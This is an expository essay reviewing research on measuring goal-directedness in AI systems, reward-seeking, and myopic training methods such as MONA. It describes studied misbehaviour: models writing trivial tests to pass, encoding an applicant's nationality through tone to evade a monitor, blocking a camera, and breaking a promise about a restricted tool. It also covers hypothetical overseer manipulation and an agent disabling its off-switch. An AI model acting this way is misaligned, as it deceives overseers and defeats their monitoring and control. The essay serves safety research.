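The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If they include the system's own actions, any policy that never randomizes can get the maximum score, including a music box's. MacDermott and colleagues therefore note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. An observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns can get a misleadingly low score.

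MEG also measures a system only in the situations it actually encounters. With every door open and exactly three moves available, both five-room robots score about 2.1 for reaching room 5, the highest possible score for three choices between two options. Telling them apart requires closing a door. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work.

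### How a system chooses

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written on AI safety, thinks behaviour is the wrong basis for deciding whether a system has a goal. Dennett's approach works well for familiar things because people already know what goals to expect of them, but they don't know what to expect of a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo also distinguishes what a designer or training process selected a system to do well from what the system is trying to do. An insect, for example, can play its part in a complicated colony without understanding what the colony achieves.

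Ngo breaks goal-directedness down into six traits. The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones. It compares them by the value of their outcomes. Its choices depend on effects that are far away or far in the future, a trait Ngo calls scale. Its parts work together on the plan it judges best. It can change that plan when circumstances change.

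Each trait is a matter of degree. Route-finding software compares outcomes to a limited extent, since it sends drivers around congestion, but it has little of the other traits. A calculator probably has none of them. This account avoids the triviality problem by requiring a certain kind of process. The music box doesn't qualify, even if some utility function fits its tune, because it did not compare that tune with alternatives.

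But nobody can yet identify this process in a large neural network with much confidence. Ngo himself doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a goal to be "explicitly represented" in a human brain, let alone a network. Researchers have mostly tested behaviour instead, changing the task or the model so that different explanations predict different results.

### Whether language models pursue the goals they receive

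A low MEG score may mean that a system does not care about a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by testing whether models use the abilities they have. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and a model that made full use of its measuring skill would average 17 cm. The model's score is 0.5. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

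The blocks in the experiment were 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the height. To estimate each model's ability, the researchers had it do only the measuring, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task.

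Most of the models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't take them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement specified by someone else, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

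The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, so the score seems to reflect something more stable than a quirk of one prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did not reach the level its abilities allowed.

Competing goals could explain part of the shortfall. Developers may train models to keep their replies short and finish promptly, which would make them less likely to measure the same block a tenth time. Everitt and colleagues measured only goals that came from the prompt, so a model might score low because it was effectively pursuing another goal. They also ran the tests in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to later systems, although the method still applies.

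Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of different sizes, one move at a time. They showed it the whole grid at every step, so it did not need to remember anything. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

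Useless keys were more of a problem. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. The simple account that the model's only goal is to reach the goal square does not predict these results. The model may have learned from other games that keys are worth having, but the experiment does not show where the attraction came from.

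The researchers also trained probes, which are small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Its activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. A probe can find information that the network does not use, so these results are weaker evidence than showing that a change to the plan changes the action. But they suggest that a call that outputs only one move can involve planning beyond that move.

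### Reward as a possible goal

None of this shows whether training has put a goal in the weights. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, an obvious candidate is the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, in training or afterwards. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of a model from a training run reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

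Written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. The model may also distrust claims in its prompt. The researchers therefore changed its beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all implied the same false fact.

Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the model starts to write more of them. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the mention of comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the model. One learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and the developer preferred for-loops, which spell out the steps, and the other learned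 the reverse.

Grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developer prefers them)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both rates and leave the gap unchanged. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer, the gaps stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool for its task. Whether the late version kept its promise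 depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behavior depended much less on that belief.

The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers had reason to expect. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its graders, and its gap for comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. The researchers trained three other models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each showed the largest gap in favour of the intended authority. Exploiting a grader does not by itself prove reward-seeking, because a model may have a fixed habit of skipping difficult software tests without reasoning about reward.

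This is good evidence that reinforcement training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about reward, at least without safety training. It does not show that reward is the model's final goal. As Højmark and colleagues say, a model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. The same grader gap could appear in a model with a short horizon, which wants only a high score on the current task, and in one with a long horizon, which seeks approval now to have influence later.

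### Goals and the choice of observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits a system. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one looking for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG scores outcomes that a system cannot affect as 0, which may handle these cases, though Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how the observer models the cases.

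A more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. Another difficulty arises if there are two mice and each one's best move depends on what the other will do. This dependence is circular, so the standard calculation for a single agent no longer applies. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they need further assumptions, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially.

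Methods that look inside the system also depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. The examples came from training with sparse and dense feedback. Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness, so the classifiers could only learn the distinction they had already drawn.

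Much of this seems right, and some of the people who proposed the measures had already accepted it. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a score reflects the evidence a particular set of variables provides. But a measurement can depend on the question without being arbitrary, because people who agree on the grid, the options and the cheese will all calculate the same score for the mouse.

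Goals that predict the same behaviour in one situation also tend to predict different behaviour in another. If somebody replaces the piece of cheese with a different piece and the mouse runs to that one instead, it did not want only the original piece. An assistant that helps its user with a project may want the project to succeed or may want whatever the user wants, and the user can find out which by changing their mind about the project. The two copies in the grader experiment serve the same purpose. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the objection, add that researchers can judge a model's actions against the map they decode from it, so that they don't mistake a false belief about the grid for a lack of interest in the goal.

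This reply is limited because a test can favour one goal only over the others that somebody thought to compare it with, and nobody can list every goal a system might have. That is awkward for safety testing, where the worry is often about a goal that nobody anticipated. The reply also leaves open the problem of several agents responding to one another, since holding one agent's behaviour fixed gives a clear answer only about how the other agent responds to that behaviour.

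### Memory and horizon in the definitions

None of these accounts requires memory between calls. AlphaGo's policy network responds only to its input, and Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for memoryless policies in Markov decision processes. In the block experiment, the conversation supplied the earlier measurements. Ngo requires that a system follow a single plan and revise it sensibly, and the map-solving robot does this without memory by working out the best plan again in each call. When systems do need a transcript or notes, they need them to succeed, whether or not they have a goal.

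The accounts differ much more in how they treat the horizon.

| Account | How it avoids trivial goals | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The goal must help to predict behaviour | Any |
| Orseau and colleagues | Complicated goals have less weight | Set by a discount factor, which can be 0 |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The observer can leave the system's own actions out of the goal | Set by the chosen utility function |
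| Ngo | The system must choose by comparing the outcomes of plans | Long, as part of the definition |
| Everitt and colleagues | The tester specifies the goal beforehand | The length of the task |
| Højmark and colleagues | Behaviour must change with beliefs about the grader | Not specified |

In the framework of Orseau and colleagues, an agent has a utility function and a discount factor, γ, which can be 0, so an agent may care only about the immediate result. The five-room robot with γ = 0 goes left from room 2 to collect a reward of 1. An observer who wrongly assumed γ = 0.9 would count this as a mistake, and after several such moves might conclude that the robot was a device. Myopia and goal-directedness are still distinct, but measuring goal-directedness may require an assumption about how myopic the system is.

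Ngo's list threatens the distinction between goals and horizons because it includes scale. A system that carefully compares plans for the next minute and ignores everything later is less goal-directed by definition. Ngo included scale because he wanted to identify systems that might seek power, and small goals give little reason to do so. To keep goals and horizons apart, it is better to count scale as part of the horizon, together with the requirement to consider long plans. A short-sighted system can score highly on everything else in the list. On that reading, the one-move chess program still has a goal, which it achieves or misses immediately.

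MEG has no minimum horizon, but a theorem about it shows that a short horizon is hard to establish. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer ones, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcomes as towards the distant one. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also seem to have a goal for tomorrow. A tester can detect such a goal without waiting until next week, but strong evidence of a goal for tomorrow cannot show that a system has no goal for next week.

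Suppose a trading program's goal is to have as much money as possible in a year. To reach that goal, it has to hold the right shares tomorrow, so a tester who looks only at tomorrow's holdings may conclude that holding those shares is its final goal. The tester could check by telling the program that the account will close in two days and seeing whether it buys different shares today.

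## Short horizons in training and in the trained system

As the trading program shows, it is hard to tell how far ahead a system's goals reach just by watching it. A developer could instead try to set the horizon through myopic training, which reinforces each action only for what happens soon afterwards. This does not guarantee myopic cognition, in which the trained system gives no weight to the distant future when it makes decisions.

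### Four ways to limit a horizon

Setting the discount factor to 0 is the strictest way to shorten the training horizon. A developer can also use a window, which gives full weight to rewards from a fixed number of steps and none to later rewards. Episodes limit the horizon too, and most reinforcement learning uses them. Finally, an overseer (a person, a program or another model) can judge each action as the system takes it, and training can reinforce the action based on that judgement alone.

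Suppose the five-room robot is in room 2, one move from a reward of 1 and three moves from a reward of 10. In the table, rewards inside the horizon have full weight. The overseer in the last row values room 3 at 9, as in the earlier calculation, and discounts that value once.

| What training counts | Score for left | Score for right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate reward (γ = 0) | 1 | 0 | Left |
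| Rewards from the next two moves | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Rewards from the next three moves | 1 | 10 | Right |
| All rewards in an episode with two moves left | 1 | 0 | Left |
| All rewards in an episode with three moves left | 1 | 10 | Right |
| The immediate reward plus the overseer's approval | 1 | 8.1 | Right |

A window and an episode give the same results here, but they differ as the robot moves. The window travels with the robot, so with a two-move window it will always find the 10 from room 3. The end of the episode gets closer with every move, and a robot that reaches room 3 with one move left can collect nothing. (Whether a system can gain by affecting later episodes is a separate problem, which concerns coordination between calls.)

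When the window is longer than one step, rewards outside it can also slightly affect the present action through the system's own later behaviour. With a two-step window, for example, the score for the first action depends on what the system does next, and training shaped that next choice with rewards from the third step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, expect this effect to be hard to predict but probably more benign than the effect of optimizing directly for the distant rewards.

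In the last row, the robot gives up an immediate reward of 1 although its training horizon is a single step. The foresight comes from the overseer, who knows that room 3 is on the way to room 5. If the overseer gave no approval for moving to room 3, the robot would go left.

### How long a step lasts

For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. A developer of language models can make a step one token (a word or part of a word), one reply, or an hour of work with a browser and a command line. Myopic training doesn't limit planning within a step, and in an hour an agent can send messages, change files and start programs that keep running long after the step has ended.

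Suppose a developer scores each 2,000-token reply as a whole and gives the model no credit for anything later in the conversation. This training is myopic if each reply counts as one step, but it has a horizon of up to 2,000 steps if each token does, because it reinforces the first token according to how the whole reply turns out.

David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, made a similar point on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. Lindner considers training chatbots on human ratings already close to MONA, because developers typically optimize a single response. For an agent doing research, he imagined judging its approach after about an hour of work instead of judging the result after a day. He would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which people could not recover. That rule is sensible, but someone has to estimate the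 safe length, which gets shorter as models become more capable.

The timing of the score also matters. If an overseer waits a month to see the results of an hour's work before scoring it, outcomes a month away can affect the score, even though the training algorithm handles one step at a time. How short-sighted a training run is therefore depends on how long a step lasts and what the overseer had seen before scoring it, as well as on the discount factor.

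### Why the trained system may still look ahead

A system that maximizes approval for each action has to predict what its overseer will approve. If the overseer approves moves that lead to room 5, the system could memorize a score for every move, or learn a map and work out where each move leads. In a large environment, the map may well be the better way to score highly in unfamiliar situations, so one-step training can favour planning.

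Richard Ngo gave a formal version of this argument. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*. Whatever these scores are, there is a reward function for which they are the long-term values of the actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation rearranged to give the reward. For example, the approval for moving right from room 2 is 8.1 and the best approval in room 3 is 9, so the reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. This matches the original problem, where the move itself earns no reward. Entering room 5 has an approval of 10 and no moves follow it, so its reward is 10. A robot that learns from these approvals one step at a time has the same best policy as a robot that learns from the rewards over a long horizon. Ngo concluded that any planning that helps one robot will help the other.

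The equivalence shows that the best policies are the same, but not that training finds them equally easily, or that people would make the same mistakes when giving approval as when writing a reward function. It also holds for any approval scores, including random ones. Like the fact that all behaviour maximizes some utility function, it is too general to show by itself that a system will be dangerous.

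Other training can also give a system a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers may instil a "character" in a model, and the model could then pursue plans that its reinforcement learning does not encourage. If each step of those plans looks fine, myopic training may do nothing to remove them.

### Next-token prediction

Language models do most of their early learning by predicting text. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss there is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that comes next. Each loss concerns a single token, so this training seems about as myopic as training can be.

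But developers train the model to reduce the sum of the losses over the passage, and its predictions share computation. At each position, the model computes an internal state, which later positions can read through attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. If hₜ is the internal state at position *t* and Lₜ is the loss for the token that follows, then the effect of a small change in hₜ on the total loss is

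∂L/∂hₜ = ∂Lₜ/∂hₜ + ∂Lₜ₊₁/∂hₜ + ∂Lₜ₊₂/∂hₜ + …

Only the Lₜ term concerns the present prediction. Suppose a change raises the present loss by 0.01 and lowers each of the next ten losses by 0.005. The total falls by 0.04, so training favours the change even though it makes the present prediction slightly worse.

Training a language model to predict existing text rewards it for preparing for later text but not for influencing that text. The passage is fixed, so the model cannot make its later predictions easier by making the text more predictable. When developers apply reinforcement learning to replies that the model writes itself, each token affects what comes later, and a score for the whole reply can reinforce early tokens for their effect on later ones.

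Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models prepare for later tokens by training them with the later terms blocked. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training clearly led models to compute things they would need only later. On natural text, the results suggested that models mostly compute what helps with the present token, and that the same information happens to be useful afterwards. Larger models prepared more, though, and the models tested were small by current standards.

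In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found more direct evidence in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active inside it. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme. This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe can give, but we can't tell from it which stage of training produced the planning, because Claude had also gone through reinforcement learning. The same uncertainty applies to the plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

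Findings that language models plan lines of verse show that training with a loss for each token does not confine a model's thinking to one token. But a plan for one line covers only about ten words, so these findings provide little evidence about goals that extend over weeks.

### One-step training with a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent reward hacking, a narrower aim than producing myopic cognition. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to get the high reward. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent disables a sensor and later exploits the lack of monitoring.

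Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. Purely myopic training keeps only rᵢ, the reward for the present step *i*. An agent that learns this way has no incentive to disable a sensor for the sake of a later reward, but it also has no incentive to do anything else that pays off later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore adds a forecast:

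rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements, or a research team. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent can then learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get a higher score by controlling that quantity directly. According to Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive on the states and rewards of the present step and all later ones, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state, reward and approval.

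The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An incentive on some quantity exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action through that quantity to something that counts in the agent's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts, so there is a path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

for each later step *j*. Under MONA, the only such paths are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ. The action still affects the later states, but no path leads from them to anything in the score for that action.

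The theorem concerns the score used in training, so it does not show what goals a trained network will have. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the present approval. It could, for instance, describe an action persuasively so that the overseer expects it to turn out well.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same scores each time. The difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used later scores to reinforce earlier actions.

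In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how well the tests covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of Gemini's tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have solved the problems too well to learn anything. They used 649 problems for training and held back 500 for evaluation.

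After about 500 training steps, the model trained with the ordinary method had learned to cheat. For one sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA models did better on good tests that neither group had seen.

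It is not obvious why MONA works here. Filan pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so it could earn as much reward in the first step as a useful one. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to broader tests without being told to, as a person would, and that Gemini had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. He acknowledged that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes the pressure to prepare a hack, but if preparing the hack and doing honest work earned equal approval, the result would depend on the model's existing tendencies.

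In the second setting, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitoring model penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English), but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

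Models trained the ordinary way scored more than 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, those models' scores fell sharply, so they must have been using nationality. They seem to have conveyed it through the tone of the summary. For two applications with the same finances, they described the English applicant's income more doubtfully. MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores. The researchers ran each method five times.

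In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a later reward can teach a model to pass on hidden information, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

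Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and collect a reward of 1 for each. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The researchers based the approval on the calculated value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended. They then varied the optimization horizon from one step to the whole episode. The agent did the task properly with a one-step horizon but learned to block the camera with longer ones.

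One set of runs also started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behaviour away, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Noisy approval made the intended behaviour less consistent, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which the agent usually succeeded without hacking.

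### Approval that depends on outcomes

Basing approval on results instead of predictions can bring back multi-step reward hacking, even when training optimizes one step at a time. The approval then carries information about the later reward back to the first step. Farquhar and colleagues found this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a copy of a model that training did not change, let the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, because a gloomy summary led the copy to reject the application.

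Designers can construct approval in many ways, and the risk increases as approval reflects more information about actual outcomes. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is restrictive because it rules out actions that the overseer could recognize as useful but could not follow up. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.

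The forecast could also come from a prediction market. But traders might notice that the loan summaries contain hidden information and bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the summary without knowing why it was promising. In the extreme case, where the overseer watches the whole task and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

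Feedback on each step is therefore different from myopic training. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" once meant something close to MONA for some people, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing their sum. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, runs the final acceptance checks on intermediate states and credits each turn with the progress the checks show. Crediting progress to the right turn improved performance, and reducing the credit for early turns made it worse. The method is useful if the checks measure what the developer wants. But the credit comes from results in the environment, which MONA excludes from approval, so an agent that learned to fool the checks could earn credit for every step towards fooling them.

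Little follow-up work on MONA itself has appeared. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. One small classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
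|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the original team released, so they do not independently replicate its result. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely does anything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that learned approval can fail to teach the task. It is still unknown whether learned approval would remain safe after enough training to teach the task.

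### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected outputs of its tests and returned them one by one. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, which is probably true if the steps are short.

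The method also cannot guarantee that the system will never carry out a multi-step hack. An action that sets up a hack may look useful for other reasons, so the agent could stumble on the hack. A shorter horizon does not always mean less total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path, worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Because of such cases, they could not prove a general relation between horizon and safety, but they still expect longer horizons to lead to more hacking in practice.

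The main drawback is likely to be weaker performance. When the approval is the value an expert places on the next state, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert in the five rooms would go right from rooms 3 and 4 but mistakenly goes left from room 2. The expert still values room 3 at 9, so the approval for moving there is 8.1, and the robot learns to go right. The robot does better than the expert because judging the next room was easier than choosing the move.

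An expert who always goes left, however, values room 3 at only 0.9. The approval for moving there is then 0.81, which is less than the immediate reward of 1, so the robot goes left and never finds the reward of 10. A robot trained this way cannot learn a plan that starts to look good only after several moves if the overseer cannot see where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that MONA could have taught AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

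Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this move was less of a problem, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that programs discovered are better examples, because players had to look about ten moves further to understand them. Lindner was optimistic about research, where he often recognizes a good proposal that he would not have come up with.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They also reported a failed auction experiment, in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried several ways to collude but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Lindner said the project had not achieved the realistic demonstrations the team wanted, though he expected them to be much easier to produce by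 then.

### Memory in an approval-directed agent

The idea of training on approval is older than MONA. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on training from human feedback, proposed in 2014 that an agent could take the actions its user would most approve of, instead of pursuing an outcome. He later asked whether such an agent would become goal-directed anyway if it had to learn what to remember.

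He imagined an agent with two learned parts. One picks an action from the agent's internal state, and the other updates that state after each observation. Training scores each action only by the user's approval, so it gives the part that picks actions no incentive to consider consequences. It does give the part that updates the state such an incentive, because a memory is useful when it helps with later actions, and training has to reinforce the memory for approval it earns much later.

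Suppose such an agent learns that people remind it of things it has forgotten. During training, it learns from a fixed record of what earlier versions did, so its choice of memory cannot affect what happens until it is running. It might then falsely "remember" that the user asked it to write something down, because the note would help it get more approval later, even though writing it would get little approval at the time. In Christiano's deliberately extreme version, the agent falsely remembers an instruction to build another AI that will maximize its future approval. He did not claim to know whether this would happen before or after systems reached human ability.

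A stateless model carries no internal state between calls that it could misuse in this way, but it may write notes. If training reinforces the notes based on success in later sessions, the model has the same incentive to misuse them. The loan summary was such a note. Ordinary training reinforced it based on the later decision, and the model learned to hide nationality in it.

One remedy Christiano considered was training the memory for approval too, which is in effect what MONA did with the summary. But people must then know what is worth remembering. Filan asked why the MONA agent decided loans so well when nothing had rewarded it for including useful facts in the summary. Lindner thought it did well because the applications were short and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. A project that runs for months would be harder to summarize.

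### Ngo and Shah on the overseer's foresight

Ngo's 2020 argument against myopic training begins with the difficulty it creates for the overseer. If training can't reward an action for its later results, the overseer has to predict those results, and so must understand in advance every strategy the agent is to learn. In ordinary training, the overseer only needs to recognize a good result. For example, an overseer who can't tell whether an email will work can wait for the reply and base the reward on it.

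Ngo then argued that the overseer's predictions restore the danger that myopia was supposed to remove. In his example, an agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time plans a bestseller that gradually wins readers over to the side of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and may find the imagined book convincing. The paragraph then gets more approval because of the manipulation planned for later. Predictions too vague to include the manipulation might also be too vague to teach the agent how to write a good novel. Ngo doubted that many levels of detail would avoid both problems.

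Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition, but he defended myopic training on other grounds. Small errors in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behaviour, because an agent may find that some extreme plan gets the highest reward. If a person approves actions one at a time, that plan is rewarded only if the person approves its steps. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race, but a person watching would not have approved of the circling.

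Ngo replied that the same attentive person could have corrected the reward. For example, an overseer who approves whatever helps to collect the most berries will also approve of gathering the power to collect more. Shah expected the overseer to object if the agent tried to take over the world for berries, and thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. He also hoped overseers would be more capable than the agents they train, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and so would not have to rely only on estimated consequences. They agreed that their main dispute was whether approval for difficult tasks can rest on anything other than predicted results.

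The MONA experiments partly support both Shah and Ngo. With a limited overseer that judged the summary itself, the hidden use of nationality disappeared and the agent still made reasonable decisions, as Shah would expect. When the approval came from playing the decision out, the hack returned, as Ngo would expect. But Ngo's objection is about tasks where the overseer needs a lot of foresight, and these tasks had two steps and a useful plan simple enough to succeed with very little.

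When Filan put the novel example to him, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be optimal under myopic training. He thought training was unlikely to reach it, because the agent would already have to be planning the manipulation, and its early steps would usually look odd. Filan answered with a case in which the agent never plans the manipulation. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer pleasantly dazed. The overseer expects to rate it well later, takes this as a sign of progress and approves it now. Training then pushes the AI towards slightly stronger versions.

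For this to happen, the overseer must predict that the result will get a high rating without noticing that the rating is achieved in a bad way. If the overseer can't predict the high rating, they won't reward the preparation, and if they notice the problem, they will reject it. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to be in this position, but accepted that a prediction market could be. Filan added the example of an agent that sets up a company or writes a program to pursue a target, where the overseer can be confident that the target will be met without knowing how.

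Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval of positions and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. But winning at Go is well defined, so the experiment would not show whether an overseer with that much foresight also rewards hidden hacks. Testing that would require a long task with a flawed reward and an overseer who understands the task well enough to teach it but not well enough to recognize every way of cheating.

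## Which property removes the reason to seek power or avoid shutdown

Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends working. An operator will switch it off after the present step unless it uses that step to disable the switch. Disabling the switch earns nothing, but the system can then keep working. The system has a memory, and its goal is to earn as much reward as it can within its horizon.

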